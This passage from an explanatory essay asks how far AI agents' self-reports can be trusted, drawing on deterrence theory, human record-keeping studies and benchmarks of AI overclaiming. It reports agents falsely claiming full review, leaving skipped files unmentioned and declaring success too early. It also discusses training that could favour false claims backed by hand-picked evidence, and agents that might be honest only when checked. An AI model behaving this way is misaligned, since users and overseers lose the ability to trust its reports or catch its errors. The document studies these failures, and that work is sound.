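Becker's model can also apply to the people around the agent. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's runs fail each year and the agent claims success after 300 of them. If 10% of those false claims come to light and each costs the retailer $2,000, its expected loss is $60,000. A tool that cut the false claims to 50 would save it $50,000, so it would buy the tool at any lower price. The penalty has changed the reports without changing anything for the agent. (A company can lose only what it has, which limits how far larger penalties can go.)

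But it would be cheaper for the retailer to keep fewer logs. If that lowered the detection rate to 5%, the retailer would save $30,000 without preventing any false claims. A penalty on the operator therefore works best when someone else holds the records that would expose a false claim, or when missing records are also penalized.

### Assumptions that may not hold

All these formal models describe an author who knows the truth and pursues a fixed aim. A language model may fit that description in some runs but not in others.

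| Model | What it assumes about the author | Why an agent may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | His aim differs from the reader's by an amount she knows | Its tendency to claim success may vary with the instructions, the task or the version |
| Lying costs | He knows the truth and bears a cost for departing from it | It may misread the test output, and it may bear no cost |
| Disclosure | He foresees how the reader will interpret silence | It may omit a result because nothing prompted it to include one |
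| Deterrence | He weighs the gain against the expected penalty | Its report may not depend on anything that happens afterwards |

Discounting a report is especially difficult when its bias varies. If an agent overstates the score by 20 points in some runs and not at all in others, a reported 60 could mean 40 or 60. Omissions are ambiguous too. An experienced salesman who doesn't mention a car's accident history probably has a reason, but an agent that doesn't mention skipped tests may have been following the format of its earlier reports, so it would be a mistake to treat every omission as the worst possible news.

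Defenders of such models argue that people don't have to calculate for the models to predict what they do. Becker rejects the idea that his approach requires perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". An AI agent might likewise act as if it had weighed a gain against a penalty because training favoured that behaviour, but whether it does has to be measured.

### Retraining as penalty or selection

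After the payments dispute, the developer might collect the false report and others like it, then train the model to stop producing them. Training reduces falsehoods in a different way than punishment does, although calling it a punishment suggests that agents have something to fear.

A penalty deters people because they expect it. A contractor who fears dismissal writes a truthful report, and the threat may work for years without anyone losing a job. Training works through selection. It makes behaviour that scored well more common in later versions of the model, and the version that wrote the report needn't have expected anything. Similarly, Becker notes that replacing a fine with prison reduces offences at least temporarily because prisoners aren't free to commit them, an effect that doesn't depend on fear either.

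Selection can also favour dishonest reports. Suppose that in training on failed runs, admitting failure scores 0.3, while claiming success scores 1 if the checker accepts the claim and 0 if it detects that the claim is false. The checker detects 90% of false claims that have no test output behind them, but only 10% of those supported by a hand-picked test run. The unsupported claims score 0.1 on average and the supported ones 0.9, so training favours supported false claims over honest admissions.

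| Reports per 100 failed runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest admissions | 50 | 20 |
| Crude false claims | 30 | 0 |
| Supported false claims | 20 | 80 |
| False claims the checker exposes | 29 | 8 |

A developer who counted only the exposed falsehoods would see a large improvement, although the number of false claims had risen from 50 to 80. (The before and after figures are invented, but the scores do push the reports in that direction.)

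Becker's arithmetic suggests a harsher penalty. If an exposed falsehood scored −10 instead of 0, the supported false claim would average −0.1, well below the 0.3 for honesty. Unlike a court, which can't collect more than a defendant owns, a developer can set that score as low as it likes. But no penalty deters a kind of falsehood that the checker never exposes.

The possibility that an agent will be retrained next month makes today's report more credible only if it affects what the agent writes now. Past retraining may make the report much more credible, and a reader can ask for the error rates before and after it, measured on runs the developer didn't use in training. Fear of dismissal also gives a worker a reason to avoid kinds of lies that nobody has caught before, whereas training reduces such lies only to the extent that its effects generalize to them.

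A future agent might foresee retraining and act to avoid it. The threat of retraining would then work as a penalty, but the agent could avoid it either by reporting honestly or by not getting caught misreporting. If it were honest only when it expected a check, its error rate in tests would be a poor guide to its error rate in actual use.

Operators can select among models too. Suppose two models both report a pass after 90 of every 100 successful runs, but the first also reports a pass after 40 of every 100 failed runs and the second after only 5. The retailer raises the likelihood ratio of a reported pass from 2.25 to 18 by switching from the first to the second. This works even if the threat of replacement has no effect on how either model behaves. But the first model's developer loses a customer, and its managers can foresee that. They therefore have a reason to train for more accurate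 reports, or just for whatever test the retailer uses, so the retailer should keep its planted failures secret and change them often.

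## Experiments and field studies on human record keepers

The deterrence model predicts that people report more truthfully when lying is more likely to harm them. Researchers have tested this prediction on taxpayers and auditors, and have also studied whether signatures and routine make people's records accurate. To count false entries, they need a better record of the same facts to compare against. Some studies had one, while others relied on share prices or indirect signs of quality.

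### Signing at the top of the form

Most forms ask for a signature at the end, after the signer has decided what to report. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four co-authors claimed that people are more honest if they sign at the top, because signing reminds them of their moral standards before they can cheat.

In the paper's first study, 101 students had five minutes to solve maths puzzles for $1 per correct answer. They counted their correct answers, threw away their worksheets and reported the total on a mock tax form. Each worksheet had a unique identifier, so the researchers could check the reports. The paper reported that 79% of those who signed the form at the bottom overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top, according to *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2023). A second study, with 60 students, gave a similar result.

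The third study covered 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles (10%) more. The researchers took this as a sign of honesty, since drivers have a reason to understate their mileage to an insurer.

Governments began moving signature boxes. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports that one local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to do so. The paper, whose authors include all five from 2012, describes six new experiments with 5,794 participants. In the closest copy of the original, 1,235 people did a similar puzzle task and filled in a tax form. Those who signed first cheated just as much as those who signed at the end. The sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a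 difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas the original difference in reported scores had been about one standard deviation.

Kristal and colleagues also noticed that before the insurance experiment began, the cars in one group had about 15,000 more miles on them than the cars in the other, a gap far larger than the effect. They suspected that the random assignment had failed, and they posted the data.

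In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published evidence that someone had fabricated the data. Real mileages cluster around a typical distance, but in this file as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. People tend to round large numbers when they write them down, but in the new readings, which customers had supposedly reported by hand, 17,498 was as likely as 17,500. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a second font and looked like copies of the other half, with a random number of miles, up to 1,000, added to each. The file doesn't show who fabricated the data.

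The journal published *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021) that September. Two years later, Simonsohn and colleagues, who write Data Colada, alleged that someone had also altered the data from the first study. An Excel file stores the order in which Excel calculates its formulas, and the order in this file suggested that someone had moved several participants' rows from one group to another.

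The data file was also a self-kept record, and for more than seven years readers of the paper had only the averages from it, which looked plausible. The raw data exposed the fabrication because whoever made up the mileages had not imitated the way people round numbers. An agent that invents a test result may leave no such trace, because a false "142 tests passed" looks the same as a true one.

### Signing compared with not signing

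The failed replications compared two positions for a signature, so they don't show that signing has no effect, as Kristal and colleagues acknowledge. One of their six experiments also included a group that signed nothing. Participants rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total, which determined how many lottery tickets they received. The average total reported in every group was above the expected 13, and signing at the bottom made no detectable difference compared with not signing.

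*Collective Honesty* (2021) found the opposite in a puzzle task. Only 2 of 20 people who signed at the top overstated their scores, compared with 9 of 23 who didn't sign. But if one more signer had overstated their score, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

Field evidence is no clearer. Kristal and colleagues describe a Guatemalan experiment in which adding a signature prompt at the start of a tax form had no effect, though everyone also signed at the end. They also mention a US government trial in which vendors declared higher median sales after officials added a signature box, but the trial's report gave no further statistics.

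*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath. People accepted an oath by ticking a box or retyping the words. The 21,506 participants, from the UK and the US, earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. The researchers knew what each person had earned. The table shows some of the results.

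| What participants promised or acknowledged | Share of income reported, on average | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information, in order to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| To give honest information, knowing that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To give honest information when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

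Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect. The most effective one named the exact figure people were about to report. This gives some support to having an accountant sign for a specific check instead of for accuracy in general. But luck probably explains part of the best result out of 21. After correcting for that, Zickfeld and colleagues estimated the oath's effect at 0.17 standard deviations, or a little over five percentage points of income. For all the oaths together, the effect was about half that size. Retyping an oath worked no better than ticking a box.

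An earlier set of seven experiments, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, also found a small effect. So a written promise probably makes some people more honest, at least when little is at stake. In the tax game, each person owed only about 20 pence on average.

These experiments test a signature as a moral reminder. A chief financial officer's signature is also meant to make her easier to punish for a false certificate, and a game with such small sums can't show how well that works.

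### Certified accounts and named audit partners

The 2002 accounting scandals provided a test with much more at stake. In June, about a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 688 large firms to certify their companies' earnings figures by August 14. If certification gave investors new information, a firm's share price should have moved when its executives certified, or fallen after the deadline if they hadn't.

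*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no such reaction for either group. In a Florida State University article (2007), Haslem said this was because "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad". But *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and found that certifying firms' shares rose more than expected, on average. Researchers can reach different answers about the same firms because they have to estimate what a share would have done without the event and decide which days to count.

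Neither study shows whether the accounts became more accurate. If investors expected almost every firm to certify, honest or not, a certificate would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and prices would not have moved, even if the order had frightened some executives into correcting their figures before they signed. A rise in price, in turn, might reflect investors' relief rather than better accounts.

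*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting* (2014) found that companies that included a certificate before it was compulsory were less likely than others to use accounting choices to push up their reported profits. This doesn't show that compulsory certificates would make companies that hadn't volunteered one more credible, as the study suggests they may, because companies with clean accounts may simply have been more willing to sign. Once every company has to sign, a certificate no longer distinguishes those with clean accounts, and it improves the others' accounts only if signing changes what they do.

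Research on auditors comes closer to testing that. UK audit reports used to carry only the firm's name, until a new rule required the engagement partner, the accountant who leads the audit, to sign personally. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies' audits before and after the change, and with audits of similar companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe. Their results generally point to better audits and significantly higher fees after the rule.

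Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reprints a passage suggesting that a more accountable partner may have the team do more work. Higher fees fit that explanation, but partners may also have charged more because they faced more risk. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) reports that the number of financial analysts following UK companies rose after the change, relative to companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, countries that had introduced partner signatures at least two years earlier.

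Nobody assigned the signature rule at random, so other changes in the UK at the time could explain part of the improvement. The researchers also had to infer audit quality from published accounts, because they couldn't know the correct figures. In the Netherlands, by contrast, several measures of audit quality barely changed after partners began to sign.

A failed audit could damage the career of a partner who signs her own name, and clients and regulators can now connect her with every audit she leads. An operator could print the model's name on each final report, but that would only help readers count its errors.

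### Income that somebody else also reports

Tax returns offer a good comparison because the same person often reports two kinds of income on one signed form, under the same penalties. An employer also reports wages to the tax authority, but only the taxpayer may know what he earned from repairing neighbours' cars.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, worked with the Danish tax authority on an experiment with more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The working-paper version put evasion at 0.3% of the income that third parties also reported and 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income. On these figures, Danes hid about 2% of their income overall, and almost nine-tenths of what they hid came from the 5% that only they reported.

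The US figures show a similar gap. In tax year 2022, the latest available, taxpayers reported wages with 99% accuracy but misreported about 55% of the income on which third parties report little or nothing, such as some business, farm and rental income, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. People and companies owed $696 billion more in tax for that year than they paid on time, according to RegFollower. The IRS, the US tax agency, based its projections largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, so the estimates would miss any more recent change in people's honesty.

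| | Third parties also report the income | Little or no third-party reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, share evaded | 0.3% | 37% |
| United States, share misreported | 1% (wages) | About 55% |

The two countries measure different things, so the table doesn't show that Americans cheat more than Danes. US employers also withhold tax from wages, which the IRS finds improves compliance further. No one assigned income to the two columns at random. People who want to hide income may choose work that pays cash, and someone who runs a business may make more honest mistakes than someone who copies a figure from a wage slip. Even a thorough auditor can miss cash payments that left no trace, so the figures for self-reported income may be too low.

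The Danish experiment also tested deterrence directly. The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. According to the 2010 working paper by Kleven and colleagues, the letters had a significant effect on self-reported income, and the effect was greater when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. People audited the year before also reported substantially more of this income. Because the authority assigned both letters and audits at random, these results are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the gap between the two kinds of income.

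The letters changed the chance of detection (Becker's p) but not the punishment (his f), so they can't show whether a harsher penalty would have worked as well as more frequent audits. They suggest that the prospect of detection matters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people report honestly out of conscience alone. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the working paper, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

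In the payments dispute, the bank provides an independent record of the charges, as an employer does for wages. For the tests, the retailer is closer to a tax authority that has only the mechanic's own return, unless the retailer has a test server that the agent doesn't control.

### Who pays the checker

A second record helps only if the person who writes it has no reason to copy the first. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. An auditor who reported a high reading could expect to lose the client.

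In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit, and the plants then cut their emissions.

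Because Duflo and colleagues introduced these reforms together, we can't tell from the overall result how much each one contributed. Repeat measurements might have worked even if the plants had kept paying the auditors, while paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little without repeat measurements. An operator applying the lesson to its own agents would have to guess which reform mattered most or adopt them all.

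Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour as well as what the regulator knew, because the plants had something to lose if the regulator learned the truth. A retailer that learned how often its agent's reports were false would have a similar reason to act if customers or an insurer could see the same figures.

### Emergency physicians' notes

A hospital note meets almost every condition that leads courts to trust routine records. A trained person writes it at work, soon after the event and under a duty to be accurate. Colleagues may use it to treat the patient, and a doctor who falsifies one can lose her licence.

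Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, compared physicians' notes with what happened in the room. Twelve observers followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters, and the researchers also had audio recordings. The researchers looked at two standard parts of the note. In the review of systems, the doctor records the patient's answers about symptoms in different parts of the body. In the physical examination, she records which parts she examined and what she found.

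The observations and recordings corroborated only 38.5% of the symptom groups in the notes and 53.2% of the body systems recorded as examined. An uncorroborated entry may still be true, since a doctor may have looked at a patient's skin without saying anything or touching him, or taken an answer from an earlier record. Berdahl and colleagues conclude only that some notes may not accurately represent what the doctors did, and they call for more research. Nine trainees are also too few to represent doctors in general, however many patients each saw.

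Still, the gap is large enough to weaken the assumption that routine makes records accurate. Electronic forms may be part of the reason, since many let a doctor record a whole list of normal findings with a few clicks. The notes then look regular and complete even if she never asked the questions. Colleagues' reliance on the notes may not help much either, because while a colleague will probably notice a wrong drug dose, few people will ever check whether a patient with a broken wrist was asked about his hearing.

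The study doesn't isolate the effect of routine, because it had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their notes without a standard form. It also didn't cover other kinds of entry, such as the time of a blood test, which a machine may record. A hospital's records can be reliable for some kinds of entry and poor for others, just as a retailer's log can be right about token counts and wrong about tests.

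### Where the results clash, and how agents differ

The results conflict most clearly on signatures. *Collective Honesty* found a large effect of signing, the dice experiment found none, and the oath study found a small one in a far larger sample. The small effect is the most credible of the three, because small samples can easily produce large effects or null results by chance. The conflict over certified accounts is harder to resolve, because share prices can't show whether the figures were true.

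The tax and pollution studies agree better with each other. Both used random assignment, and in both, people reported more accurately when someone else was likely to find out the truth. The study of doctors is consistent with this. The doctors had a great deal to lose from a false note, but their licences were at risk only if somebody compared the note with the examination, which hardly anyone can do outside a study like this one.

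These findings depend on human traits that an agent may lack. Psychologists attribute the effect of an oath to people's wish to keep seeing themselves as honest. Adding the same oath to an agent's instructions might also change its reports, but perhaps because careful statements tend to follow such promises in the human writing the model was trained on. The effect could then be larger or smaller than in people, or disappear in the next version of the model.

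The taxpayers who reported more after an audit remembered it the following year, but an agent that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones can't learn from an audit that way. The Danish letters worked on people who would have had to pay if an audit caught them, and a model that reads the same threat faces no financial loss.

The incentive in Gujarat could reappear in a different form. An agent doesn't depend on its client for the next contract, but the operator chooses which model checks the work and may prefer one that finds few faults. The doctors' problem may also reappear, because an agent can fill in every field of a report template without running the tests. Fatigue and full waiting rooms don't cause this in agents, so the shorter shifts that might help doctors wouldn't help here.

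An operator could run the oath experiment on its own agent for very little money. The operator would choose several hundred tasks on which the agent is bound to fail at least one test, add the oath to the instructions for a random half, and count the false claims of success in each half. The experiment should also include tasks the agent can complete, in case the oath merely makes it report failure more often regardless of the result.

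## Measurements of how accurately agents report their own work

Researchers can often check an agent's final report against the harness's log. If they assume the log is accurate, they can count how often agents report work they didn't do.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five long but feasible review tasks. The tasks are a release-readiness review of a payments service (221 source files), a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100 files), a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a work plan for a software team (519 documents). For each task, the agent writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped its review. The prompts do not pressure it to claim success.

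Smyth and colleagues tested eight proprietary models in their developers' command-line tools and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs in total.

The coverage test is deliberately lenient. A file counts as touched if any tool result contains even one line unique to that file, including as a search hit. Reading by a subagent, a helper given part of the main agent's work, also counts. A program determines this from the log. If a run missed at least one file, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) compares the brief with the list of touched files and classifies whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or falsely claimed to have read everything.

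In one run of the release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", though it had never opened 46 of them. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unopened.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed full coverage |
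|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (100 runs) | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 (100 runs) | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-luna (100 runs) | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 (100 runs) | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| All twelve models (1,140 runs) | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs, and in 622 of those (80%) they hid or denied the gap in their reports. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but its reports usually omitted the files it had skipped.

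These rates describe demanding reviews, not agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between AI developers.

### The weight of a claim of complete review

Before reading a report, someone who knew only the totals would put the chance that a run touched every file at 366/1,140, or 32%. Suppose all 366 complete runs claimed full coverage. With the 409 false claims, 775 reports would then make the claim, and 366 of them (47%) would be true. The likelihood ratio is

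(366/366) ÷ (409/774) ≈ 1.9

So even on this generous assumption, a report that claims a complete review is more likely to be false than true.

The actual ratio is probably lower, because assuming that every complete run made the claim gives the highest possible ratio. The judge examined only incomplete runs, so nobody counted how many complete runs made it. In at least one complete run, a security audit, GPT-5.6-luna touched all 100 files and described the areas it had covered without claiming to have read every file. If 80% of the complete runs made the claim, the ratio would be 1.5 and the probability 42%. If only 53% did, the claim would not help distinguish complete runs from incomplete ones.

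The lenient definition of a touched file also makes the claim look more reliable than it is. Agents read every line that was unique to its file in only 19% of runs (about 220). If agents said "I read everything" in all 366 runs where they touched every file, that statement raises the probability that they literally read everything from 19% to only 28%.

Many readers will notice only that a report mentions no gap. That is even weaker evidence that the work is complete, with a ratio of at most 1.2, because agents left out or denied the gap in four out of five incomplete runs.

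The highest possible ratio for a claim of full coverage is about 1.4 for Claude Fable 5 and about 10 for Grok-4.6. Grok's actual ratio could be far below 10, because a model that rarely claims full coverage after an incomplete review may also rarely claim it after a complete one.

### Requiring subagents

Smyth and colleagues then took six of the models and either required or prohibited the use of subagents, with 600 runs in each condition.

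| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Runs that falsely claimed full coverage | 207 | 98 |
| Incomplete runs that hid or denied the gap | 81% | 94% |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio of a claim | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Highest possible probability that a claim is true | 55% | 81% |

Claims of full coverage were much more reliable with subagents, mainly because more of the reviews were complete. The claims themselves became only slightly more informative.

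Delegation could have caused the rise from 81% to 94% without making any agent less candid, because it changed which runs were incomplete. The runs that were still incomplete may have been those in which agents were least likely to notice a gap. For example, an agent that receives six summaries from subagents may not know which files the subagents skipped.

### Missed defects

Each task contained one to four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. In the release check, Claude Opus 5 left 46 modules unopened. One of them contained an error in customers' running balances, which the review missed.

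Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 2% of the others, so the false claim of full coverage didn't cause the misses. Runs that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 77%, so an admission didn't indicate a thorough review. But someone who reads an admission knows to look further, whereas someone who reads a false claim of full coverage may approve the release.

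### Work reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues checked the accuracy of agents' reports from ordinary use. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool results before it, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established, but not merely because a test was missing.

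Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. They also tested an automated detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports. The detector's published scores imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful, about one in five, which is lower than the rate for whole reports. An engineer who relies on a single claim is therefore less likely to be misled than one who relies on the whole report.

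The detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. Yang and colleagues warn that the detector's judgments may contain some of the same errors as their own labels, which would make these scores too high.

Their breakdown of false claims comes from the 339 withdrawn or corrected claims discussed earlier, not from these reports. Some claims fall into more than one category.

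| Kind of claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests and pushing the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It reported "All clean" from a line showing only that a code checker had examined 236 files |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | It named one component as the cause of silent audio without isolating it |
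| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" from a health check on the previous version |

In the first and last examples, the tests had passed and the service was healthy, so a reader who checked only whether the agent's evidence was genuine would have accepted both reports.

Because users chose which claims to challenge, these percentages may not hold for the 162 unfaithful reports. Yang and colleagues don't offer 37.24% as an estimate for the whole collection, because they couldn't settle every claim and kept reports with unsettled claims in the total. Developers chose to publish these logs, so the sample contains no private company code.

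### Complaints from developers

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and exports from another logging tool. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

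The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, most often by claiming success too early. The only more common problems were breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%).

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it isn't the probability that a report is false. It excludes accurate reports and false ones that no developer noticed. Even if the agent's report in the payments dispute was false, it would not have entered the data, because nobody challenged the agent during the session and the customers complained to the retailer a week later.

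Misreporting grew as a share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of complaints per user message fell. The share could therefore have risen without agents making more false reports. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the increase in share was no longer statistically significant.

Both studies use SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues started from Tang and colleagues' labels to find the withdrawn claims they studied, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

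The forum post *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a much lower rate for SWE-chat, with severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. It counts a false claim as severe only if the consequences were serious, as with an untested release, or the conduct was flagrant. In one flagrant case, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent recorded specific decisions that the user had never made. The two rates are compatible because a miscounted list of files would make a report unfaithful under Yang and colleagues' definition but would fall far short of severe here.

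### Reports checked against a separate system

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, compared agents' reports with an independent record. They asked seven models to copy a file to another storage site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program read the site's state every three seconds until a 30-second deadline, and its readings never reached the agent.

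Without any added fault, the copy arrived in time in 33 of 56 runs. Agents reported completion in 24 of those 33 runs and in 21 of the 23 that missed the deadline. Because this study counted reports after both outcomes, it gives an actual likelihood ratio instead of an upper bound:

(24/33) ÷ (21/23) ≈ 0.8

On these numbers, a report of completion lowered the probability of success slightly, from 59% to 53%. With so few runs, chance could explain a ratio below 1. The definition of success was also strict, since the original prompt didn't tell the agents about the deadline and a few files arrived after it.

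In a second comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues gave some agents the exact destination and deadline and told them to keep checking until the copy succeeded or time ran out. Failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 runs, but the agents still reported six of the eight as complete. As with subagents, the work improved much more than the reports of failed work.

### Developers' own measurements

Developers also test whether models falsely claim to have completed tasks, and they describe the results in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic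 in the GPT-5.6 card. Smyth and colleagues do not quote any rates from these cards.

Developers report all of these results themselves. They choose the tasks, the definition and what to publish, and they gain from a low rate of false claims. A weakness they acknowledge deserves more credit than a favourable score, for the same reason that courts credit statements against interest. But to use a developer's rate, a reader would still need to know how often the model made the same claim truthfully.

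### What each study counts

| Study | What counts as false | Who decided | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | A claim of full coverage when the agent missed a file | A program measured coverage and a language model classified the claim | 53% of incomplete runs |
| Yang and colleagues | A claim that the records contradict or don't support | Two researchers | 37% of work reports |
| Tang and colleagues | A misreport to which a developer objected | A language model, with human checks on samples | 23% of complaints |
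| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe overselling | A language model, with a second one challenging severe findings | 1.8% of sessions |
| Orzechowski and colleagues | A report of completion when the file missed the deadline | A program reading the storage service | 91% of failed runs |

The rates differ so much mainly because they have different denominators. The 53% and the 91% measure how agents report work that has already fallen short, which gives one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. The 37% measures how often ordinary reports contain errors, including ones that don't affect any decision.

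The judges have different weaknesses too. When Smyth and colleagues ran their judge eight times on each incomplete run, it gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases, but it could be consistently wrong. Orzechowski and colleagues tried a language model that read only the agent's transcript. It accepted none of the 23 failures, so it let through no false reports of success, but it also did not accept 20 of the 33 successes.

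### Carelessness or deception

None of these studies can show that an agent intended to deceive. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question, because a claim to have read an unopened file is false whatever caused it. Tang and colleagues tried to identify the cause of each episode but couldn't for about 48% of the misreports. The forum post's rubric separates mistakes with some basis from baseless fabrications, but it counts a fabrication as flagrant even when the log contains no evidence of what the model believed.

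Many of the errors appear to be careless. In the file-copying study, agents had checked something before 20 of the 21 false reports. Five times they mistook the successful submission of a transfer job for the arrival of the file, and four times they mistook a directory's total size for the file's size. They also failed to report nine successful copies as complete, which is hard to explain as an effort to look successful. Smyth and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave a model a single defective proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly and approved the proof, as though it had matched the proof to a familiar argument without checking the text.

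Other cases fit this explanation less well. In six of the copying runs, the agent read that nothing had arrived and reported completion anyway. In OverclaimBench, Claude Sonnet 5 once opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. It had no ambiguous tool result to misread. This doesn't prove deception, because a model might produce the sentence that normally accompanies a finished review without anything like a plan to mislead.

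Whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie can determine whether its human author goes to prison, but it matters much less to the engineer deciding whether to release the payments service. If she believes that an agent has read 221 modules when it has read 175, she will skip the same checks and release the same bugs either way. Mistakes and lies also count the same way in the likelihood ratio.

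The cause of misreporting affects how reliable measured error rates are, because an agent that misreports to look successful may do so less when it expects a check. These studies can't show whether this happens, because they didn't vary whether the agent expected its report to be checked.

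## Tests of whether an agent log can be checked

The studies of agents' reports mostly treated the harness's log as accurate. That assumption fails if someone edits the log after the run or if the harness records events incorrectly. Hash chains, signatures and timestamps can expose later edits. Detecting an entry that was false when written usually requires a second record of the same events.

### A hash chain with three entries

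A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, a change to one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text together with the fingerprint of the entry before. Suppose the harness logs three events from the payments update. (The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.)

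| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 Payments tests started | None | a3f1 |
| 2 | 14:01 141 tests passed, 1 failed | a3f1 | 7c02 |
| 3 | 14:02 Update deployed | 7c02 | e95b |

A week later, an engineer changes entry 2 to "142 tests passed". An auditor who recomputes its fingerprint gets 51d8, but entry 3 still carries 7c02, so she knows someone has changed the log. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose fingerprint is a3f1, not 7c02.

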